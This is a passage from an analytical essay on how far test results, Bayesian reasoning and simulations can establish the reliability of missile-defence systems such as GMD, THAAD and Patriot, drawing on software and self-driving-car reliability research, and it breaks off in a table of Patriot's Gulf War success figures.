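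Officials have often answered doubts about a single interceptor by saying that the defence would fire several. In 2003 Edward Aldridge, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told the House Armed Services Committee that with one to three interceptors per warhead "the effectiveness would be in the 90% range". The Los Angeles Times, which reported his testimony, also quoted Adm. Timothy Keating, the head of US Northern Command, who told senators in 2007 that he was "as confident as I know how to be" in the system.

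Aldridge's range covers very different claims about interceptor reliability. To reach 90 per cent, a single interceptor would need to be 90 per cent reliable, while three independent interceptors would need to be only 54 per cent reliable each. GMD's prototypes had hit in five of eight tests (62.5 per cent) by the end of 2002. At that rate, at least one of three independent shots would hit about 95 per cent of the time. The test record could therefore support his figure for three interceptors, if the shots were independent, but not his figure for one. By 2014, officials familiar with the MDA's projections were telling the newspaper that a single warhead would probably require four or five interceptors.

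With a single-shot reliability of 0.57, the rate in the 12-of-21 record, the calculation for four independent shots is

1 − 0.43⁴ ≈ 0.97.

This figure is uncertain because the single-shot rate is uncertain. For four independent shots, it is 0.81 if the single-shot rate is 0.34, the lower end of the interval, and more than 0.99 if the rate is at the upper end.

Now suppose that in 10 per cent of attacks a shared fault disables all four interceptors. The overall single-shot rate is still 0.57, so in the other 90 per cent of attacks each shot must succeed with probability 0.57 / 0.9 ≈ 0.633. The defence then stops the warhead with probability

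0.9 × (1 − 0.367⁴) ≈ 0.88.

The chance of failure has risen from 3 per cent to 12 per cent, although each interceptor is as reliable as before. Firing eight interceptors would help little, because no number of shots can raise the chance of success above 0.90.

GMD has had faults that could work this way. The Los Angeles Times reported that the kill vehicle's inertial measurement unit, which it uses to guide itself, had malfunctioned in seven flight tests. Scientists suspected that vibration during the ascent had caused some of the test failures, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, called vibration a "systemic problem". Every interceptor in a salvo goes through the same kind of ascent, so assuming that they fail independently would be unwise without evidence, even though vibration might disable some and spare others.

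Even when no shot has a fault, shots can fail together because some targets are harder to stop than others. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a single-shot success rate of 0.90, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.24. The average is again 0.57. Four shots stop nearly every easy target but only 67 per cent of the hard ones, so the defence stops 83 per cent of targets overall, fewer than in the example with the shared fault.

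Software engineers found the same effect when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are inherently difficult, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too.

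Shared faults matter most in a larger attack. In 2014 GMD had 30 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of seven warheads. If each shot independently had a 0.57 chance of success, the defence would stop all seven warheads 78 per cent of the time and would almost never let all seven through. If the average chance per shot were still 0.57 but a fault disabled the entire fleet in one attack out of ten, the defence would stop all seven 79 per cent of the time and let all seven through whenever the fault occurred.

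Single-interceptor tests can reveal a defect that interceptors might share, but they do not show how often shots in a salvo would fail together. By the zero-failure rule, it would take 29 salvo tests without a joint failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that joint failures happen in less than 10 per cent of salvos. GMD's March 2019 test, which used two interceptors, was one such test. Butler and Finelli warn against reading too much into the absence of joint failures. In one of their examples, joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if failures were independent, yet testers would most likely see none in 100 years.

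### After engineers fix a fault

A missile programme does not test one unchanging design. When an interceptor misses, engineers look for the cause and fix it, and then they have to decide what to do with the old results. Suppose a system hits nine times, misses once, receives a fix and then hits ten times in a row. The bound at 95 per cent confidence depends on how the analyst treats the miss:

| Treatment | Record | Lower bound |
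|---|---|---|
| Keep every trial | 19 of 20 | 0.78 |
| Count only trials after the fix | 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| Delete the miss because the fault is gone | 19 of 19 | 0.85 |

Deleting the miss gives the highest bound but has the weakest justification, because it assumes that the fix worked, that it introduced no new fault, and that the nine earlier hits still describe the altered system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that running the altered system for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Counting only the trials run after the fix is the safest choice, and in this example it lowers the bound only slightly.

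GMD's CE-II kill vehicle shows why that caution is sensible. It missed in January 2010, and investigators partly blamed a contractor who had left out a small wire that locks a part in place. The MDA repeated the test that December, and the CE-II missed again. It hit for the first time in June 2014, after further changes. If only tests after those changes are counted, the CE-II had one success in one trial that summer.

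GMD's intercept test counts give little support to claims that the system got better or worse. In March 2004 Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, argued as if fixes could only help, telling a Senate committee that "every one of the new missiles will be better" than its predecessor. Ten years later, the Los Angeles Times concluded that GMD's performance had got worse. By the MDA's scoring, GMD hit in five of its first eight intercept tests and in three of the next eight. If its hit probability had never changed, five or more of those eight hits would fall in the first eight tests by chance about 31 per cent of the time.

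Reliability-growth models offer a more disciplined way to use results from successive versions. An analyst records how long the system ran before each failure, assumes that engineers fixed the fault each time, and fits a curve to the lengthening gaps to estimate the current version's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini did this for a command-and-control program. After the 40th failure and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th failure and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold while total running time had grown nearly 12-fold.

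The same diminishing returns appear consistently in other data. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers fix those first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each one is harder to find and removing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Growth models need many failures, and the failures have to come from conditions like those of real use. A programme with 20 intercept tests in 20 years has too few for a trustworthy curve, although its software and ground equipment may produce enough. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues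 recommend these forecasts for planning but argue against basing safety decisions directly on them. (A component that learns from data makes the problem worse, since each retraining may create a new version.)

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian methods let an analyst give old evidence partial weight. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for R based on everything known before the new tests. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the binomial probability of the new results and rescales the product to total 1, which gives an updated distribution called the posterior. The posterior gives probabilities for R itself, such as a 67 per cent chance that R is at least 0.80.

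Suppose an old interceptor hit in eight of 16 tests and its redesigned successor has hit in all four of its own. One analyst considers the successor a new design and starts with every value of R between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her posterior is proportional to R⁴, and the probability that R is at least 0.80 is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Her colleague believes that much of the old design survives in the new one. He gives the old record half weight, as if it were four hits and four misses, and adds it to the same starting point. His posterior is proportional to R⁸(1 − R)⁴, and the probability that R is at least 0.80 is only 0.10. Her average estimate of R is 0.83, and his is 0.64.

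Both analysts have the arithmetic right. They disagree about how much the two interceptors have in common, an engineering question that four tests can't settle. If the new interceptor went on to hit 40 times out of 40, she would put the probability above 99 per cent and he would put it at nearly 99 per cent, so the choice of prior would hardly matter. Missile defence programmes rarely run that many tests, so anyone who publishes a Bayesian figure should also publish the prior and show the result under at least one less favourable prior.

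### The limit on proving that failures are very rare

For failures that must almost never happen, the zero-failure rule requires an impractical amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock applied it to American roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

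Aircraft control software must meet stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of one in ten billion hours. A tester running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years on average to see one failure. Growth models do not make the testing time practical either. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend lines from six experimental programs to this level of reliability, they estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

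Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. To claim an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must therefore either see the program run that long without failing or start with very strong evidence of another kind.

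A proven success rate of 0.90 would be a considerable achievement for an interceptor system such as GMD, and nobody claims that it works 999,999,999 times in a billion. The limit on what trials can show matters more for wrongful engagements, such as a Patriot battery firing at a friendly aircraft. A defence system may stay switched on for thousands of hours beneath civilian air traffic, and it could make that mistake in any of them. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that it would do so less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a wrongful engagement. A hundred units running continuously could accumulate that in 125 days, but they would all run the same software, and hours with no aircraft overhead would add little evidence.

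Operating hours are useful only if somebody records them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes this problem in road safety, where US companies must report the crashes of their automated cars but not the miles driven. Outsiders cannot calculate how often a company's cars crash without knowing their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they said they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can practically collect. Fast computers now allow far more simulated tests than in 1993, but it is then uncertain whether the simulator, and the program that marks each result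 as right or wrong, can be trusted. Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued similarly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind the Bayesian reply, argues that "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions", and that those precautions justify some confidence before the first test drive. It is difficult to use that confidence without inventing a complete prior distribution, and when there are few or no failures, the invented details may determine the result.

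Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.01." Many different priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference searches all of them for the one least favourable to the claim and reports the result. For n trials without a failure, the lowest possible probability that reliability is at least 0.90 is

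0.8 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.90ⁿ).

The formula assumes that a good system only just meets its goal of 0.99 and that a bad one falls only just short of 0.90, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. The result passes 95 per cent after 17 trials, compared with 29 under the zero-failure rule. It takes eight trials if prior confidence is 90 per cent and 31 if it is 50 per cent, so a weak prior gives no advantage over the zero-failure rule.

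If one of the 17 trials is a miss, and the assessor believes that no system of this kind could have a failure probability below 0.001, the guaranteed probability drops from 95 per cent to 18 per cent. The drop is so large because, in the least favourable case, a good system would be nearly perfect and would hardly ever miss in so few trials.

For very rare failures, the method reduces the testing needed, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify. If an assessor is 80 per cent sure that a car causes at most one death in ten billion miles, the same formula cuts the death-free miles needed from 275 million to about 144 million.

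The prior confidence needs evidence too. If an assessor knows only that a developer's previous n projects all met their goals, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes out of four would justify 83 per cent. But the formula works only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are. A prior confidence of 80 per cent would be hard to justify for an untried kind of interceptor rushed into service.

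Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that no prior is conservative for every claim, so an analyst can easily be less cautious than intended. If the assessor with 80 per cent prior confidence and 17 clean trials wants the probability that the next ten shots all succeed, their method gives at least 0.87. The least favourable prior for this claim places the doubt at a failure probability of about 0.06. An analyst who reused the earlier prior, which places it at 0.10, would get 0.88, which is slightly too high.

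Small departures from independence between tests can change conservative results significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develop versions of the method for tests that may be correlated. These versions better fit a defence programme that fires many shots on the same day with the same equipment.

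Poor records can also undermine a cautious analysis. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that decides whether to intervene when a car's planned movement looks unsafe. In their invented example, the software makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor has to guess how many were of each kind, and Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A drone defence can make the same two kinds of error, and four missed drones in 50,000 decisions would support a very different reliability claim from four false alarms.

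## Checking whether tests and simulations resemble a real attack

THAAD's record of 16 hits in 16 attempts supports a reliability of at least 0.83, but only against missiles like the test targets and in conditions like those on the test range. Every success rate is an average over the mix of conditions that the testers chose. Suppose a system stops 90 per cent of targets in easy conditions and 30 per cent in hard ones. If nine tests in ten are easy, its expected score is

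0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84.

If nine attacks in ten are hard, the same system stops only 36 per cent of all attacks. A hundred more tests with the old mix would measure the 84 per cent rate more precisely but would provide very little information about the 36 per cent rate. A carmaker can find out how often it rains where its customers drive, but in war the attacker chooses the mix and has every reason to choose conditions in which the defence does badly.

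Anyone comparing a test with a real attack should ask how fast the target flew, how it looked to radar and infrared sensors (its signature), and whether decoys flew with it. They should also ask how many targets arrived together, whether anyone jammed the radars, what the weather was like, how much warning the crew had, and which version of the interceptor it fired.

According to DOT&E, THAAD last fired an interceptor in a flight test in fiscal 2019 and will not do so again until fiscal 2027, while the MDA has kept changing the system's software. In October 2023, an Aegis ship engaged two short-range ballistic missiles and two cruise missile drones at the same time. This was the largest test of its kind in the Indo-Pacific region, but a real raid could be many times larger.

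The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised an unrealistic test target as early as 1980, in *High Altitude, High Speed Target Program Should Either Be Modified*. The Pentagon was developing the target to imitate fast, high-flying enemy aircraft and cruise missiles, but GAO found that it would not meet several approved requirements and so could not properly test American air defences.

### Covering many conditions with few tests

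Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Seven conditions with only two settings each make 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Test ‘Realistic,’ Syring Insists* (2017) put the cost of one GMD intercept test at $244 million, so running each combination once would cost about $31 billion.

Statisticians have a partial solution, called design of experiments, in which testers change several conditions at once in a balanced pattern. The eight invented tests below cover all seven conditions:

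| Test | Target | Decoys | Jamming | Raid | Weather | Crew warned | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | No | No | One | Clear | Yes | Old |
| 2 | Fast | No | No | Several | Rain | No | Old |
| 3 | Slow | Yes | No | Several | Clear | No | New |
| 4 | Fast | Yes | No | One | Rain | Yes | New |
| 5 | Slow | No | Yes | One | Rain | No | New |
| 6 | Fast | No | Yes | Several | Clear | Yes | New |
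| 7 | Slow | Yes | Yes | Several | Rain | Yes | Old |
| 8 | Fast | Yes | Yes | One | Clear | No | Old |

Each setting appears in four tests, and any two settings of different conditions, such as a fast target and rain, appear together in two. To estimate the effect of jamming, an analyst compares the four tests with jamming against the four without it. Both groups contain the same number of fast targets, rainy days and so on, so the effects of those conditions roughly cancel out. Changing one condition at a time from Test 1 would also take eight tests, but each changed setting would appear in only one of them.

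The design cannot identify interactions, in which two conditions together have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose the system misses only in Tests 7 and 8. Those are the only tests that combine decoys with jamming, so the combination may have caused the misses. But they are also the only tests in which the old interceptor faced decoys or jamming, so it may have been vulnerable to either one. The results fit all three explanations equally well. A manager who blamed the old interceptor and replaced it could be badly wrong, because none of the eight tests uses the new one against decoys and jamming together. No test combines more than four of the six harder attack conditions.

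Sixteen well-chosen tests would separate the effect of each condition from the effects of pairs of conditions, but the effects of some pairs would still be impossible to tell apart. Small numbers also remain a problem even with a good design. Eight hits in eight tests would give a lower bound of only 0.69 at 95 per cent confidence for the average over those eight combinations, and the four tests with jamming, taken alone, would give 0.47.

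The crew of an anti-drone gun could run such a series of tests in a few days and repeat it. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system has averaged less than one intercept test a year, so its testers can try only a few combinations of test conditions and have to use simulation to estimate how it would perform in the rest.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Army began planning the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1976 to test whether an interceptor with its own infrared sensor could find, track and collide with a target resembling a Soviet warhead. It flew four tests in 1983 and 1984, and the last, on 10 June 1984, destroyed its target. This was the first time anyone had destroyed a ballistic missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, without a nuclear explosion. After later allegations that the Army had faked the result, Congress asked GAO to investigate.

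GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defences by making near misses look like hits. The plan was in place for the first two tests, but GAO found that it had not affected their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test, the interceptor steered by its own sensor, not towards a homing beacon, and the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target.

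However, the Pentagon had made the target easier to see in infrared and had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. It also concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the experiment's performance.

It was sensible to use a bright target to test whether an interceptor could steer itself into a collision, because if the sensor had never found the target, the test would have ended before the steering began. The hit was genuine, and it was good evidence about steering but much weaker evidence about finding a real warhead. Congress needed to know about both, and anyone who did not know about the brighter target could easily have overestimated what the hit proved. Some members worried that accounts of the test had helped to justify the $30 billion spent on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President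 Reagan's programme for a shield against Soviet missiles.

### Decoys in tests of GMD

In space, a light decoy travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so a kill vehicle may have to choose one of several objects. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019) reviews the public record on GMD's first 18 intercept tests and concludes that none used realistic decoys.

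In 1997 and 1998, before the first intercept attempt, two kill vehicles flew past groups of objects to observe them. According to Wright, they could not distinguish some of the decoys from the mock warhead, and testers did not use those decoys in the intercept tests that followed. GAO's *Missile Defense* reports that the programme manager reduced the number of decoys "after considerable debate". The remaining decoys looked clearly different from the warhead, and engineers gave the kill vehicle data in advance on what each object would look like.

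A test in July 2000 suggests how much the advance information mattered. A decoy balloon failed to inflate properly while a television crew was filming Kadish, the programme's director, who remarked that the decoy would not look as expected and that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so the test did not show how serious the problem was. In a real attack, the enemy's decoys would not look exactly as expected either, and the enemy might also disguise the warhead.

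Many of the tests provided no evidence about decoys. By the MDA's count, GMD hit its target in ten of the 18 tests. Wright's account implies that decoys were present for seven of those hits, because two of the ten tests had none and in a third the decoys failed to deploy. Prototypes made five of the seven hits, so by the end of 2018 production-type interceptors had hit a target accompanied by decoys only twice, in 2014 and 2017.

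The MDA described the 2014 test, FTG-06b, more favourably. A slide from Vice Adm. James Syring, then its director, labelled the objects around the target "operationally realistic countermeasures". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FOIAed Missile Defense Documents* points out that he did not say how much information the system had beforehand about their appearance. If it had a description of every object, it only had to match each one to its description. Wright also cites the MDA's report to Congress, in which the agency rated the difficulty of picking out the warhead as similar to that in earlier tests and near the "minimum" level.

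Wright works from briefings, photographs and published video, and he admits few details are available about the decoys used in the 2014 and 2017 tests. He also judges realism partly by what an enemy could build. In 1999 the US National Intelligence Council thought that a country able to make long-range missiles would have many ways to disguise a warhead, but that does not show what North Korea has done. His conclusion that the tests were easy is better supported than any particular idea of what a realistic test would contain.

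### The argument over FTG-15

On 30 May 2017 the MDA launched a target from Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands and a GMD interceptor from Vandenberg in California. The interceptor hit the target north-east of Hawaii. In a hearing that the House Armed Services Committee published as *Fiscal Year 2018 Priorities and Posture of Missile Defeat Programs and Activities* (2018), Syring said the target was the longest-range one the agency had ever flown and the intercept had the highest closing speed, the speed at which interceptor and target approach each other. He described the test as "an exact replica" of what the country would face if North Korea attacked.

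Grego and Wright (2018), in *Incremental Progress but No Realistic Capability*, checked these statements using the government's warnings to ships. Had the interceptor missed, the target would have had to fall inside the closed area of ocean, whose far edge was about 5,800 kilometres from the launch site. The Pentagon classifies any ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres as intercontinental. The target therefore counted as intercontinental, and it did fly further than the one in 2014.

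But a missile with that range, fired from North Korea, could reach Alaska and no other American state. Los Angeles is about 9,300 kilometres away, and a missile aimed at it would be travelling at about 6.7 kilometres per second when its engines stopped, compared with at most 5.9 for the test target. The Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target* reports that Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, also said the target was slower than a missile bound for Los Angeles.

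The speed was one of several differences between the test and such an attack:

| Condition | FTG-15 | Attack on Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Target range | At most 5,800 km | About 9,300 km |
| Target speed when its engines stop | At most 5.9 km/s | About 6.7 km/s |
| Warhead's motion | Steady | Possibly wobbling or tumbling |
| Decoys | Apparently one, easy to distinguish | Unknown |
| Numbers | One target, one interceptor | Unknown number of missiles, several interceptors for each |
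| Light | Sun behind the kill vehicle | Any |
| Crew's warning | The day and a rough time window | Possibly none |
| Main radars | Wake Island and the Sea-Based X-band Radar | Japan and Alaska |
| Interceptor | CE-II Block 1 | A mixture of versions |

Some of these differences made the test harder than a real engagement. Syring pointed out that the crew fired one interceptor but would fire more in a war.

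Others made it easier. The floating Sea-Based X-band Radar was used in place of older radars in Alaska, which provide much less detail. Syring said that the system could tell warheads from decoys without it, Breaking Defense reported, but FTG-15 did not test this because the radar took part. Asked about the sunlight, he replied that the test was "within the operational envelope". That may well be true, but one test in favourable light does not show that the system works throughout the envelope. Before FTG-15, GMD had attempted one intercept at night, in 2002, and the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster.

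FTG-15 also tested only one version of the interceptor, which limits how far the result applies. According to DOT&E, the MDA had installed five interceptors of that version by the end of September 2017 and planned to add three more by December. The test therefore directly represented fewer than one in five of the 44 interceptors planned for the whole fleet.

Grego and Wright accept that FTG-15 resembled an attack on Alaska in several ways. They argue, however, that North Korea would be unlikely to attack Alaska, because its missiles are too inaccurate to hit small targets there. They calculate the chance that a missile lands within a distance R of its aim point as

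P = 1 − exp[−0.69 × (R / CEP)²],

where CEP is the radius within which half of all shots land. With a CEP of 10 kilometres, they give a 12 per cent chance for an attack on Anchorage.

That figure is the chance that the whole area of heavy blast damage would fall inside the main part of the city. The same formula gives a chance of about 61 per cent that the area would at least overlap the city. Those odds might satisfy an enemy who wanted to threaten Anchorage, so this part of their argument is weak. Their objection about range and speed is stronger. Even if FTG-15 had copied an attack on Alaska perfectly, it would have given little evidence about defence against faster missiles aimed at Hawaii or California.

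FTG-15 was good evidence that one interceptor can collide with another object in space, at a closing speed that Grego and Wright estimate at 10 kilometres per second. Tom Karako of CSIS told Breaking Defense that "hit-to-kill deniers" would now find their case harder to make. But hitting an object in a test does not establish that GMD would pick the right one in an attack.

### How the testers reply

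Testers can reasonably start with simple tests, because a difficult decoy makes little sense until they know that the sensor works. GAO describes the flights of 1997 and 1998 as checks on whether the sensor could operate in space, whether engineers had calibrated it accurately and whether it could detect small differences in infrared emissions. After those two flights, the programme planned 19 intercept attempts by 2005. Early plans included tumbling warheads in 2001 and 2002, but Wright found that none had flown by 2019, although the United States had deployed GMD in 2004. The need to start with simple tests does not justify claims about difficult attacks that testers never simulated.

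Range safety explains other differences between tests and a real attack. Testers have to keep ships and aircraft out of large areas of the Pacific, so the crew learns roughly when a test will happen. Syring told reporters that the target carried no homing beacon and that nobody notified the defence system of its launch. Planners also arranged for both objects to be descending when they collided in FTG-15, which reduces the debris left in orbit. These concerns justify testing over open ocean with a particular geometry, but they do not explain why the decoys were easy to recognise.

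Each test costs $244 million, which also gives managers a reason to avoid conditions in which they expect to miss. Saving money could still have been a poor reason to leave out harder decoys, since they need not add much to the price of the rocket. The more serious concern is that if the kill vehicle steers toward the wrong object, engineers may lose their only chance that year to study the final collision.

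Claims that a test was realistic are hardest to assess when the realistic conditions are classified. Syring said that FTG-15 had replicated a scenario that worried the military, "without going into classified details". Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from judging a success. After the two-interceptor test of March 2019, Grego said that public information did not show "how high the bar for success was set", according to The National Interest's *U.S. Missile Defenses Just Killed an ICBM In a Test*.

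The Pentagon's test office reports on classified tests, which partly makes up for the secrecy around them. In April 2016 the office stated that the MDA had not used complex countermeasures in any of its missile defence tests. After the FTG-15 test, it credited GMD with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that used "simple countermeasures". Its conclusion about decoys was therefore close to that of the outside critics.

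### Extending live tests with simulation

DOT&E reported that GMD had "performed without fault" in FTG-15, but said that quantifying its effectiveness would require extensive ground testing using accredited simulations, which the MDA had not yet done. A simulation can cover the many combinations of conditions that live tests leave out, but it needs three kinds of check before anyone relies on the results.

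Verification checks whether a simulation does what its designers intended, for example whether simulated rain weakens a radar signal by the amount they specified. Validation checks whether real rain has that effect, by comparing the simulation's predictions with measurements. Accreditation comes last and covers only one stated use, because a model accurate enough to check whether a radar and a launcher exchange messages correctly may be useless for estimating how often the interceptor hits.

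A handful of live tests produces too few hits and misses to show whether a simulation that predicts a 95 per cent success rate is more accurate than one that predicts 60 per cent. Testers learn much more by comparing the simulation with the details of each flight, such as when the radar first detected the target, how far its track was from the true path and where the interceptor struck. One flight can provide hundreds of these comparisons, although all come from the same conditions.

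Data from even one flight can be hard to obtain. The destroyer USS *Jack H. Lucas*, the first to carry a new Aegis radar, tracked two medium-range missile targets in fiscal 2024. DOT&E wrote that performance anomalies left gaps in the data needed to validate a simulation of the new system. Data for validating models of intercept debris can also be hard to obtain. Fragments from a first hit may confuse the sensors that guide the next interceptor. Validating a model of those fragments requires more live tests, against targets with realistic payloads, before testers can use simulation to rely less on live testing.

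In fiscal 2024, more than 90 per cent of the models of individual weapons and sensors used in MDA ground tests were accredited, but newer threat models and the debris models were not. Simulated engagements also depend on the threat models, so an excellent model of the radar cannot make up for a poor model of the attack.

In November 2023, the Army assessed a new radar for Patriot using only a three-day simulated air battle with unaccredited models, contrary to the approved test plan. DOT&E said this "created uncertainty that the results represented reality" and judged the assessment inadequate. Patriot itself still has no accredited model for the MDA's ground tests. The Army had been developing one, called the Battalion Simulation, but by fiscal 2024 it had not supplied enough verification and validation evidence to justify accrediting the model for assessing performance.

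There is also a risk of circular reasoning. Engineers can measure their own interceptor, but they usually have to estimate the enemy's missile from intelligence. Syring said that the MDA built its tests around forecasts of North Korean and Iranian missiles three years ahead. If the agency builds both its live targets and its simulated threats from the same forecast, the two may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Their agreement would validate the model of the target, not the forecast behind it. (Software trained on simulated attacks can inherit the same mistake.)

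Running a simulation more times does not make it more like a real attack. Suppose a system stops 9,000 of 10,000 simulated missiles. The statistical margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, but if real missiles are much harder to recognise than the simulated ones, the system might stop only 50 per cent of them.

DOT&E recommends testing against "parametric" threats, whose characteristics testers can change systematically, instead of a single best estimate of the threat. If the defence succeeds across a wide range of speeds and signatures, an error in the estimate matters less. If a slight change in one characteristic makes it fail, the defenders know which intelligence they need most. Data from real attacks can also correct the estimate. DOT&E says that the MDA's analysis of such attacks in fiscal 2025 was highly valuable and identified features that the agency should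 add to its tests.

### The test office's assessment for fiscal 2025

DOT&E published its fiscal 2025 assessment of American missile defences in March 2026. It listed five leading challenges, all unchanged from the year before:

1. realistic representations of current and emerging threats in flight and ground tests;
2. an adequate set of accredited simulations with well-understood limitations;
3. cyber-attacks on the defence system;
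4. getting different weapons and sensors to work together and coordinate their engagements;
5. better test ranges and instruments.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) develops targets and threat models to represent them. If that continues, a target may be realistic when engineers design it but out of date by the time they fly it. DOT&E also found that live tests and simulations included too little variety in countermeasures, jamming, debris and raid sizes. It said that the MDA often designs a flight test to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to resemble combat.

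The MDA had been developing a detailed simulation of the complete missile defence system, but it removed the project's funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation.

In December 2024 DOT&E disapproved the MDA's master test plan, version 26.1, because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. Part of the problem was two ageing ships that collect data during tests over the ocean. The MDA has since received full funding to replace one ship and partial funding for the other, which DOT&E says resolves one of the major reasons for its decision. The MDA expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. It has also begun revising its whole approach so that it can test more often.

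DOT&E judged that regional defences had demonstrated they could stop small numbers of medium- or intermediate-range missiles with ranges below 4,000 kilometres, as well as representative raids of short-range missiles. It also judged that GMD had demonstrated it could defend the United States against a small number of missiles that had ranges above 3,000 kilometres and used simple countermeasures, provided that the full network of sensors supported it. The office had attached almost the same conditions to its judgement of GMD eight years earlier, after FTG-15.

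## Using combat results as evidence

In a real attack, the target is certain to be realistic because the enemy built it and chose when to fire it. But combat lacks most of what makes a test informative. The incoming missile carries no instruments, nobody has agreed beforehand what will count as a hit, and the crews have to put defence ahead of collecting data.

The longest argument over a combat record concerns Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, the first combat use of a ballistic missile defence. Iraq fired the Al-Hussein, a lengthened version of the Soviet Scud missile, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. About 80 of these missiles landed in or near the two countries, and Patriot engaged about 44 of them, 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. These figures come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review of the dispute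 by an American Physical Society panel. The exact numbers are still secret.

The Al-Hussein was a harder target than Patriot's engineers had prepared for. The Iraqis had cut the warhead from about 1,000 to 300 kilograms and lengthened the fuel tanks, which made the missile faster and less stable. It usually broke up on re-entry, so the radar detected a warhead, sometimes spiralling, ahead of a stream of debris. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that Patriot could not engage this missile when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Army and Raytheon changed the software in less than a week.

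### How the official success rate fell

During the war, officials said that Patriot had stopped every Scud it engaged. Their later figures were lower:

| Date | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96% | Scuds intercepted, 45 of 47 |
| May 1991 | 69% | Overall success |
| April 1992 | 59% | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted, about 26 of 44 |
| April 1992 | 52% | Warheads destroyed |
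| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed, in the Army's "high confidence" category, about 11 of 44 |

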